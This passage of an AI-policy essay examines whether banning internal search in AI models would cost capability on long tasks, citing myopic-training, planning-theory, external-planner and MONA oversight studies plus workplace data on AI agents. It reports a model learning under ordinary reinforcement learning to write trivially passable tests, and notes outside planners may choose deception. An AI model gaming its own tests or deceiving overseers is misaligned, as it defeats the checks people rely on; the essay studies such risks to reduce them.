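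Both kinds of planning increased with model size, so these results are a limited guide to the strongest current systems, which are probably much larger. Training may also matter. During ordinary training on text, a model is given the correct next word whatever it predicted, so a poor start never affects the words that follow. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from what it has already written, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could encourage more planning. The 7-billion-parameter model in the digit-counting experiment had been trained with reinforcement learning and still showed little foresight, although its tasks were short and a poor start did little harm.

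### A model trained not to prepare for later words

In all the experiments so far, researchers tested a model that had already learned whatever planning it does. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, instead changed the training. After a poor prediction, training normally adjusts the computation at the token where the model made the prediction and at earlier tokens, whose results the network can look up. The adjustment at earlier tokens can teach the network to compute things that will only be useful later. Wu and colleagues removed that adjustment, so that the computation at each token served only to predict the next one. They call such a model myopic.

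The comparison is unusually close to what a test of the ban would need, because both models have the same design and training text. With the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, the ordinary model had an average prediction error of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The difference of 0.12 means that the geometric mean of this probability was about 11% lower for the myopic model.

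A third model, which could see only the current token, had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small language model mostly reuses what it computed to predict the next word, and computes little specifically for later words.

Two further results suggest the loss is more harmful than it looks. The myopic model was slightly better at the beginning of a text, where it could use all its computation to predict the next word, but it fell behind as the text got longer. The training sequences were only 64 tokens long, so this experiment can't show whether the gap would keep growing over thousands of tokens. The gap also grew with model size in a series of larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, these models had first been trained in the ordinary way, and the larger ones may have had more to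 unlearn.

Wu and colleagues also built an artificial task that requires preparation. The model receives a series of random numbers and sometimes has to sum a complicated function of each of the last ten. This is easy if it has computed the function for each number as it arrived, but hard if it has to compute all ten values at once. In one version of the task, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Myopic training can therefore hurt performance only slightly on ordinary text but severely on a task that depends on preparation.

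Myopic training still differs from the ban. It removes the incentive to prepare for later tokens, whether or not the preparation involves search, but leaves the model free to search for the best next token. A model can compute a useful value in advance without comparing plans, so the ban might reduce performance less than myopic training does on tasks like this one. It might reduce performance more on tasks where choosing the next step well requires comparing alternatives.

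### What follows for each kind of ban

The evidence suggests that a rule against all deliberation, written or internal, would cause a large and growing loss of capability. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has roughly the horizon that GPT-4 had with reasoning and tools three years earlier. If the horizon without written reasoning keeps doubling every 373 days while the other doubles every 131, that lag will grow by about eight months a year. The horizon without written reasoning would then take about eight years to grow from three minutes to 12 hours. This comparison has all the weaknesses already described. But the rule would also remove internal search, which these tests left in place, so the actual loss could be greater.

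The same results are fairly encouraging for the ban on internal search alone. If a model's network contains little readable information about the text eight tokens ahead, the model is unlikely to be carrying a detailed plan for a day's work from one token to the next. Most of the planning in long tasks probably happens in written reasoning and in the model's responses to tool output, and the ban permits both.

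A restricted model could also make up for some of what it lost by writing more. Suppose the ban removed everything that lets GPT-5.5 immediately answer a question that takes o3-mini 1,500 tokens. GPT-5.5 could still try to work through the question in writing, as o3-mini does. The ban's main effect would then be to add time and computation, at least for reasoning the model can break into steps small enough for a network without search.

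But the network still determines what gets written. When a model lists three ways to fix a program, its network has selected those three and left out others, much as a chess network selects the moves that a search program then examines. If a little internal search improves these selections, banning it would make many choices slightly worse. Over a long task, this could add up to a large loss, even if no single pass would have contained a long plan.

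As in the earlier example of added failures, whether that loss would grow over time depends on whether general progress also reduces the mistakes the ban causes. A model that checks its work and can undo a bad step would lose less.

No experiment described here measures how many extra mistakes the ban would cause. Researchers can use myopic training to compare matched models with and without an incentive to prepare, but Wu and colleagues measured only short predictions and answers, not long tasks with written reasoning.

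The case for a small penalty also depends on how current models work. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation in a system that does not pass through something people can read, such as written reasoning. In an ordinary language model, the number of layers limits that chain. A model that passed its internal numbers directly from one step of reasoning to the next would not have this limit. It could search at length without writing anything, so a ban on internal search would take away more of its ability but also prevent more hidden planning.

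## Whether long tasks need deep planning

The argument's second premise, that the ban is a greater handicap on longer tasks, could be true in two ways. Longer tasks might need deeper look-ahead at each decision, or they might just contain more decisions where a little look-ahead matters. Theoretical results in machine learning address both possibilities, but they support different conclusions. Even if a long task needs foresight, it might come from a written plan, an outside planner or a human overseer instead of the network.

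### A trap two steps deep

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* gives the most direct proof that choosing one step at a time can fail. Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which has a score of 0.6, and action B, which has a score of 0.5. Neither action earns any points immediately. The only step available after A also earns nothing, while the only step available after B earns 1,000 points. An agent that picks the higher score takes A and ends with zero points, while an agent that adds up the points from this step and the next takes B. The 1,000 could be any number, so there is no limit to the loss.

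Considering more options at once does not help if the agent ranks them by the same scores. For an agent that keeps the ten best partial plans, the proof adds eleven decoys that all score higher than the good plan, so the agent discards the good plan after the first step.

But the trap is only two steps long, and the proof extends it to longer tasks by adding idle steps at the end, so the loss does not depend on length. The result also depends on a misleading score, since the proof does not assume that the score reflects later payoffs. If training had taught the agent to score actions by their eventual payoff, B would score higher and the agent would choose it without looking ahead. Chess value networks do something similar, but imperfectly, which is why search still makes them stronger.

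A further result in the same paper does involve length. For an agent that can see the payoffs of the next *k* steps, counting the present one, there are tasks of *H* steps where

loss ≥ R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋.

*R* is the largest payoff of any single step, and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof uses a series of choices whose payoffs always arrive one step too late for the agent to see. With *R* = 1 and a task of 101 steps, an agent that sees one step loses at least 50 points, and an agent that sees nine loses at least 10. With 1,001 steps, they lose at least 500 and 100 points.

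This is the best formal support for the second premise, because an agent with fixed look-ahead loses more points as the task gets longer. But the look-ahead needed doesn't grow with the task. An agent that could see one step further would make every choice correctly, whether the task had 101 steps or 1,001. The limited agent earns nothing at any length, so its percentage loss never changes. The proof constructs a worst case, so we can't tell from it how often real tasks look like this.

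### Knowing what actions do

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals that take many steps must have learned a world model. This model is in effect an estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action.

The proof shows how to recover this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button sometimes turns on a light. Before a series of 100 presses, the agent must choose between two goals: having the light come on at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. Its first move reveals which goal it is pursuing. If the light comes on 30% of the time, a perfect agent switches from one goal to the other when *r* is about 30. Longer series give more precise estimates, so an agent that succeeds at longer goals must have a more accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes just needs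 to know which of two buttons is more likely to turn on the light, not how likely either is.

An agent can have a world model without searching over it. A taxi driver may know every street in a city and still take familiar routes without comparing alternatives. A network could likewise predict its environment accurately but choose actions by learned rules. The theorem depends only on how the agent behaves, so a system denied internal planning could satisfy it.

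The result still implies that a restricted system that handles many long goals would already have the knowledge that search requires and would lack only the procedure for comparing plans. Developers might also extract the world model from the system's choices and give it to an outside planner, although the proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely. A system built for a single long task might not need a general world model.

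### Long problems with short horizons

The strongest formal case against the second premise comes from Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They asked how far ahead an agent must search to find the best next action if it judges everything beyond that point by playing at random. Their algorithm tries every sequence of the next *k* actions, finishes the task randomly *m* times after each sequence, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With *A* possible actions per step, the effective horizon is

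effective horizon = k + log_A m,

using the values of *k* and *m* that solve the problem most cheaply. The number of steps the algorithm has to simulate is *T*² times *A* raised to the effective horizon, where *T* is the length of the task.

A game with four possible actions at each of 100 steps has about 10⁶⁰ possible action sequences, too many to try. But if the algorithm can identify the best action at each step by trying each one and then finishing the game randomly 16 times, the effective horizon is 1 + log₄ 16 = 3. The algorithm then needs 100² × 4³ = 640,000 simulated steps. Doubling the length of the game without changing its effective horizon only quadruples that number.

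Laidlaw and colleagues built 155 deterministic environments from common reinforcement-learning benchmarks and calculated the best actions exactly. In many of them, the action that was best if followed by random play was also best if followed by perfect play. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms usually succeeded in these environments and usually failed in the others. The effective horizon predicted the algorithms' performance better than earlier theoretical measures did.

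So a long task may need only shallow search, which fits the earlier finding that MuZero learned well from search trees only two steps deep. A network could even learn the average result of each action during training and then pick the best action without searching.

However, the effective horizon is short only if random play gives useful information about each option. Random play doesn't do this on a combination lock with 100 digits, because every wrong sequence gives the same result. It also doesn't in the chess combination where a player gives up her queen, because random moves after the sacrifice almost always lead to a worse position. An early decision in a research project could be similar, since a good choice of data helps only if competent work follows. The 155 environments were games and puzzles, and nobody has calculated the effective horizon of a month of office work.

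### When small mistakes grow with length

A restricted system could also learn by copying an expert that plans, as the chess transformer copied Stockfish. But one mistake can take it into a situation the expert never encountered, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a learner departs from the expert with probability *ε* per step in situations the expert encounters, and each bad step loses at most one point, its total loss over *T* steps can be as much as *εT²*.

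With *ε* = 0.1%, the bound is 10 points on a task of 100 steps, or 10% of the most the learner could lose, and 40 points on a task of 200 steps, or 20%. Mistakes that the expert could repair do less harm. If the learner trains on situations that its own actions lead to, and undoing any single mistake loses at most *u* points, the bound becomes *uεT*. With *u* = 5, that is half a point on 100 steps and one point on 200, or 0.5% of the most the learner could lose in both cases.

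For many years, researchers took the faster growth to be a basic weakness of learning from recorded demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that it is often avoidable. The paper analyzes a learner that maximizes the probability it assigns to the expert's actions, which is how language models usually learn from text. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one rule covers the whole task, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. Longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same rule, which makes up for the extra chances to go wrong. If the task is worth one point for success and nothing for failure, the expected loss doesn't increase with length either.

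This result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's rule. If the expert chooses by searching, a learner that can't search may be unable to represent that rule, and then some of its errors will remain however many demonstrations it sees. The result is therefore reassuring for restricted systems that copy the expert's routine work, but much less so for those that have to copy its difficult decisions.

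### Do rules of thumb suffice for realistic tasks?

Commenters on an online version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues debated at length whether a network without search could learn those difficult decisions. One claimed that rules of thumb alone were enough for any level of performance, even if adding a hard-coded search would improve the result further. He expected that training with all of today's computing resources could produce a very large collection of rules that played chess well. A co-author of the paper replied that it was a matter of degree, since performance keeps rising as a system does more search.

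Another commenter invented a game to refute the claim. On each turn, a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that looks random. After ten turns, the first player wins if the final hash's first binary digit is 1. There seems to be no pattern to learn, so a player has to try possible moves. The first commenter agreed and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he admitted he could not yet define.

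The game is a good example of a task that needs search, but a poor example of a task that needs more search as it gets longer. In the one-player version, choosing at random wins half the time. If the hash behaves like a coin toss, a player who tries both options on the last turn wins 75% of games. Trying every sequence for the last two turns raises this to 94%, and for the last three turns to 99.6%. Searching earlier turns as well adds almost nothing, so a thousand-turn game needs no deeper look-ahead than a ten-turn one. With two players, deeper look-ahead remains useful because the opponent can look ahead too.

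The discussion next considered whether learning is a realistic task that needs search. The first commenter replied that people learn reasonably well without doing much that he would call search. A third participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. The child first tried moves at random and took them back, then began to recognize solutions early, and returned to trial and error when the puzzles became harder. This looks like search, but the child did it on the physical board, while her parent often did it mentally. A restricted system could similarly try moves in writing or in a program, wherever it can undo them.

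The first commenter accepted that someone who knows a puzzle's rules can search by simulating moves, but pointed out that people usually lack a model that lets them do this. He also observed that search carries over to new situations only if the searcher can identify the available options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. This weakens the case for search, and equally the case for outside planners, on the long, open-ended work where, under the second premise, search is needed most.

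*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay on how search might appear inside networks, rejects a sharp division between search and rules of thumb. It predicts that search in current networks is mixed with a messy set of such rules and will become stronger gradually as models improve. If so, a developer could not simply remove a search module, and trying to remove all search would probably damage useful rules too.

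### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, shows that a very long task can require almost no look-ahead. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

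The researchers broke the task into single moves. Each call to a language model contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for finding the next move. The system made several calls for each move and accepted the first answer to lead by a set number of votes. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often indicate that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not trained to reason at length, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

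Voting has a strong effect because each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of a correct decision. If each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, a required lead of *k* votes gives

chance of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With 99% accuracy per move and no voting, a model has practically no chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move and gives the model a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. If the ban made each step slightly less accurate, a few more votes could make up for it.

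But voting helps only when the correct answer is the most common one. If a restricted network chooses correctly 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%. The errors also have to be reasonably independent, and the repeated runs in METR's data suggest they often aren't.

A more basic objection is that someone has to find the decomposition. A player who does not know the rule needs a great deal of foresight or insight to work out that the largest disk can move only after 524,287 moves of smaller ones. A player who knows the rule can do without either, by moving the smallest disk in a fixed direction on every other turn and making the only other legal move in between. Meyerson and colleagues supplied that rule, so they tested their system's execution, not its planning.

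Routine work could be divided into steps once, by a person or through an unhurried written analysis, and a restricted system could then follow that plan indefinitely. In research, each result may change which steps are still worth doing, so the plan has to change too. The penalty would then depend on how often a long task needs a new plan and how well the restricted system can write one.

### Written plans of different lengths

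Two experiments from 2026 tested how far ahead language models need to write out their plans. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of agent that answer questions using search tools and databases. One calls a tool, reads the result, then decides on the next call. The other writes out every call in advance, and a program runs them, returning to the model only if a call fails.

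One of their example questions is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. An agent has to look up Google's workforce, identify Instagram's parent, look up the parent's workforce and compare the two. This takes four calls, three of which must happen in order. The researchers tested four models on about 3,000 questions of different lengths and shapes. They found no evidence that the step-by-step agent was more accurate, even on questions with longer chains of dependent calls, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

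This is evidence that doing well on such tasks does not depend on planning a particular distance ahead. It does not rule out a need for planning, because both agents could see the whole question, which largely determines the steps. The tests are also well specified, with fixed tools and failures that a program can detect. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that deciding one step at a time may be better in exploratory work or where conditions change quickly.

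Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, gave 12 models the record of a partly completed task and asked for the next one, two or three actions. Every model's accuracy fell as the number of actions rose. The researchers conclude that current models are better at reacting to the latest result than at keeping several future actions consistent with one another.

Accuracy would fall even if later actions required no more foresight than earlier ones. A model that gets each action right 80% of the time, independently, would get three in a row right only 51% of the time. The better comparison is between these short predictions and complete plans for whole tasks.

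| Model | Complete plans correct | Next one to three actions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 10.7% | 49.6% |

The weaker models lose 38 or 39 percentage points when they have to plan the whole task, but GPT-5 loses three. If a gap in planning ability widened as models improved, we would expect GPT-5 to lose more than the weaker models. The two columns come mostly from different test cases, but Sun and colleagues also found that complete plans were harder in a comparison of 300 matched cases. A language model graded the answers, and the strongest models tested date from 2025.

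Criticism also improved complete plans much more than short predictions. When another model diagnosed the errors in a plan and the original model revised it, the share of correct plans from the largest InternVL model rose from 22% to 60%. Criticism and revision raised the same model's accuracy in predicting the next few actions from 79% to 81%. A restricted system could use this method, since the plan, the criticism and the revision are all in writing. But the models in both experiments were free to search internally while they wrote, so neither experiment shows how good a restricted model's written plans would be.

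### Moving the search outside the network

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* also tested an outside planner. Its program, FLARE, has a language model propose actions, simulates sequences of up to three steps, and compares their outcomes. It then takes only the first step of the best one and plans again. To answer the test questions, the agent had to follow links in a database of facts, some of which looked promising but led away from the answer.

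| Method | Traps chosen at the first step | Recovery after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring single step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several partial plans, same scores | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE raised accuracy on the hardest of three question sets from 59.8% with single steps to 71.8%, averaged over four models and two agent programs. Accuracy fell as the number of links needed to reach the answer grew, but it fell more slowly with look-ahead. When the researchers forced every method to take a correct first step, the methods performed about equally, so much of the loss came from one early choice.

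The FLARE study and the one by Otani and colleagues used some of the same question sets but tested different things, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. FLARE's simulations reveal where each link leads, whereas even a complete written plan does not. Most of FLARE's diagnostic tests also used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may be worse at judging a link by how it looks.

FLARE supports the view that long tasks can need look-ahead. But all its planning runs in a program outside the network, which weakens the case that banning internal search would hurt performance. Training can also substitute for some of the look-ahead. On simulated household tasks, an agent that chose single steps succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 77.8% with FLARE and 77.4% for an agent that had instead learned by reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting.

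How much outside software can add in general is still unknown. *The Horizon Gap* concludes from a survey of 1,547 papers that the software around a model often limits how long a task it can complete. It also lists measuring how much of long-task ability comes from the model and how much from that software as one of the field's most important unsolved measurement problems. The software includes memory and error recovery, so even if it contributes a lot, not all of that contribution would come from planning.

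Outside planning may also bring back the danger that the ban was supposed to remove. A program that picks whichever action leads to the best predicted outcome is still an optimizer, and it will choose deception if deception scores well. One commenter asked Hubinger and colleagues how hard-coding the search could help with a bad objective, since the network would still supply the objective. The reply was only that hard-coding might prevent a network from developing its own search.

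Still, moving the search outside the network lets people log every candidate plan, limit how far the program looks ahead and stop it before it acts. The evaluation of those plans is harder to inspect. FLARE has a language model compare and score possible futures, so the choice of plan depends on judgments inside a network. A more thorough search is also more likely to find a plan that the network rates highly by mistake. The ban on internal search would not stop developers from using external search to build the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit.

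### Letting an overseer look ahead

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a method that takes the foresight from an overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and their co-author David Lindner discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

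- ordinary credit = reward now + all later rewards
- MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval now

The agent can therefore learn to take steps that have benefits much later, if the overseer recognizes their value. It has no incentive to set up a later reward in a way the overseer does not understand or would not approve of.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that even faulty programs passed. With MONA, the later reward did not affect the tests' training score, and the model did not learn to write such tests. A model trained with a shorter horizon can therefore do better on the real task when a longer horizon rewards cheating.

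MONA restricts training for long-run outcomes, but it does not prevent the network from searching internally within a step. It could complement the ban, since an outside planner trained or selected for long-run results would otherwise have the incentive that MONA removes. But two tasks of the same length can make different demands on the overseer. Checking a set of tests takes little foresight, while approving the first experiment in a year-long project requires the overseer to predict what it will make possible. If the best step looks pointless to the overseer, MONA gives the agent no reason to take it. MONA's cost would therefore rise with task length wherever people, even with AI assistance, judge steps less well when the payoff is further away.

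## Whether valuable work is moving to long autonomous tasks

Even if long tasks need deep planning, the ban becomes more expensive over time only if AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue from long tasks that AI systems carry out alone, as the argument's third premise implies. METR's time horizons show that models can complete longer and longer tasks on a benchmark, but the claims that companies use models for longer tasks and that customers pay more for them each need separate evidence. A company with a model that can work alone for a day might use it for only a few minutes at a time, and its customers might pay more for that short work than for day-long tasks.

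### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's own research staff. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. In a November update that revised the method, OpenAI estimated that unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

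The odds of success therefore rose faster on the longer tasks. In March, the odds were twice as high in the shorter group as in the longer one, but by October they were only 1.6 times as high. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two groups, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, not far from METR's 131 days, although a curve through two points is only a rough guide.

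Some of the rise may come from how researchers choose tasks. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The figures overstate progress if staff learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they handed over harder ones.

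Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. In this table, the rates for technical questions and training environments come from the iXBT article, and the others come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
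| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The gap between the best and worst kinds of work is 54 percentage points, while the gap between the two task lengths is 11. Length may explain some of the difference between kinds of work, but monitoring a training run can take days and, like the accountant's ledger, needs little look-ahead. Building a training environment probably requires more, including foreseeing how a model might exploit a flaw in it.

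Much of the long work was also not autonomous. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of the text that the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were using agents for longer tasks, but they still chose the direction themselves.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

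In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard to the same kind of data. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company's data give directly because Naam adjusts for failures caused by researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests or by broken tools.

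Naam then compares these lengths with predictions from benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and in METR's data the 80% horizon doubles with each increase of about five points. He extrapolates from this relation and gets horizons 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the real one at Google.

Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, more than twice the four hours that Naam gives as METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. If we use four hours instead, the gap at OpenAI is fifteenfold. But OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, so this figure may understate the gap.

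Another part of the gap comes from whose time is counted. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold difference in speed would leave only a threefold or fourfold gap. Familiarity with the work could therefore explain most of the gap, though Naam is right that it cannot explain all of it.

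The choice of success rate matters as much as the choice of data. The curve drawn through OpenAI's two groups implies an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted his number and the curve's estimate is extrapolated far below the shortest group. Still, the curve shows how the 50% horizon can more than double while the 80% horizon barely changes, because success rose faster on the longer tasks and flattened the curve. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. Failures caused by unclear requests or broken tools would keep the 80% horizon short even if the agents improved quickly.

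The main evidence on the other side is METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Naam acknowledges this result but also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

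METR's finding and Naam's could both be true. Agents that are reliable only for minutes can speed up research if each researcher runs many of them. According to the iXBT article, by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at once. The agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. If this is how AI speeds up research, the value comes from a large amount of short or supervised work, which is evidence against the third premise.

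### How long users leave an agent alone

Outside the AI companies' research departments, most agents still work for short periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with its models, including those in Claude Code, its programming agent. The median turn, which lasts from a user's instruction until the agent stops, took about 45 seconds. Latent Space quotes Anthropic as saying the median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

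The Decoder reports that the longest turns did get longer, with the 99.9th percentile (the duration only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so better models are probably not the only cause.

These durations are much shorter than METR's horizons partly because they measure how long the agent runs, while METR's horizons measure how long a task would take a person. An agent may need only minutes for work that would take a person hours. Its runs are also shorter because it stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. A median of 45 seconds therefore means that a person is usually nearby, though the tasks are not necessarily trivial.

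Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. In the full text of the study, which The Greek Courier reposted, the company reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This supports the direction of the third premise, though the data predate the strongest current models.

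People can rely heavily on an agent without leaving it to work unattended. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A programmer who gives it a new instruction every few minutes may get as much value from it as one who leaves it to work overnight.

### Whole projects and single assignments

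The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the kind of work in the third premise, because agents must complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The average project therefore took a person about 25 hours and cost about $600. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety and written by the index's creators, explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

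Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the top rate to Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

This is good evidence that agents can increasingly do some long, valuable jobs without help. It is weaker evidence about planning, because many projects involve 3D models, architecture or video, and an agent may fail at these if it sees poorly or lacks the right software. The 16% is also a share of projects rather than of hours or dollars, so if the agents succeed mostly on short, cheap projects, they automate less than 16% of the value.

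Models do far better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional assignments. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. It reports a win rate of 70.9% against industry professionals in December 2025. *After Automation* puts the best models at about 85% by mid-2026.

Task length may explain some of the difference between 85% and 16%, but so may the subject matter and the fact that GDPval tasks come with a defined goal. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change during the project. If a person keeps redefining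 the goal, they are supervising the work, so it is less autonomous however long it takes.

Newer tests show that models are improving at office work, but not that they can do it without supervision. Artificial Analysis (2026) places GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its test of long office projects, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra also scored highest on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks with emails, calendars and bills. But UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all models, about 10% of the attempts that reached the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. People can't stop checking an agent's work until it is consistent, and GPT-6 Astra was inconsistent even on these fairly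 short tasks.

### Selling a long job in short pieces

AI companies do not appear to publish their revenue by task length. OpenAI's internal spending gives some indication of value, and it suggests that customers may also pay for shorter or more closely supervised work. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, when the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

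A 40-hour job can also be split into shorter tasks for the agent. Suppose the half-life model holds, with a horizon of ten hours for the unrestricted system and five for the restricted one. Suppose also that someone checks each piece and has the agent repeat it if it fails. The table shows how many hours of work each system must attempt, on average, to finish the job once. The hours are human working time.

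| Division of the job | Unrestricted system | Restricted system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour piece | 640 hours | 10,240 hours | 16 |
| Eight 5-hour pieces | 57 hours | 80 hours | 1.4 |
| Forty 1-hour pieces | 43 hours | 46 hours | 1.07 |

Dividing the job into eight parts reduces the disadvantage caused by the ban from a factor of 16 to 1.4. This requires about 11 checks for the unrestricted system and 16 for the restricted one. If each check takes 15 minutes, the person spends four hours supervising the restricted system on a job that would otherwise take 40 hours.

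The calculation optimistically assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the checker can recognize a good piece. The second assumption is nearly true for software with automatic tests. But the first piece of a research project may be the choice of which data to collect, and nobody can check that choice after five hours. The customer then either pays an expert to judge it in advance or leaves the agent to run the whole project. The job belongs with the tasks in the third premise only if the agent runs the whole project.

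Dividing the job would also help unrestricted systems, taking them from 640 hours to 57. Companies therefore have a reason to sell long jobs in checked pieces even without a ban, as long as checking costs less than the failures it prevents. As models become more reliable, checks prevent fewer failures, and the time people spend on them becomes a larger part of the remaining cost. This is the strongest economic reason to expect work to move towards longer unsupervised tasks.

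### When one step holds back the rest

Other jobs cannot be valued piece by piece, because one bad step ruins the whole. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the simplest version of the model, a project's value is proportional to the product of its steps' success rates. If an agent completes nine steps with 99% reliability each and a tenth with 50%, the project succeeds 46% of the time. Having a person do the tenth step with 99% reliability raises that to 90%.

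With perhaps an hour's work, the person has almost doubled the project's value. Better agents make that hour more valuable. If the other nine steps were 90% reliable, the person would add 19 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 45. Value can therefore concentrate in the short steps that agents do badly, even as agents take over nearly all the hours of work.

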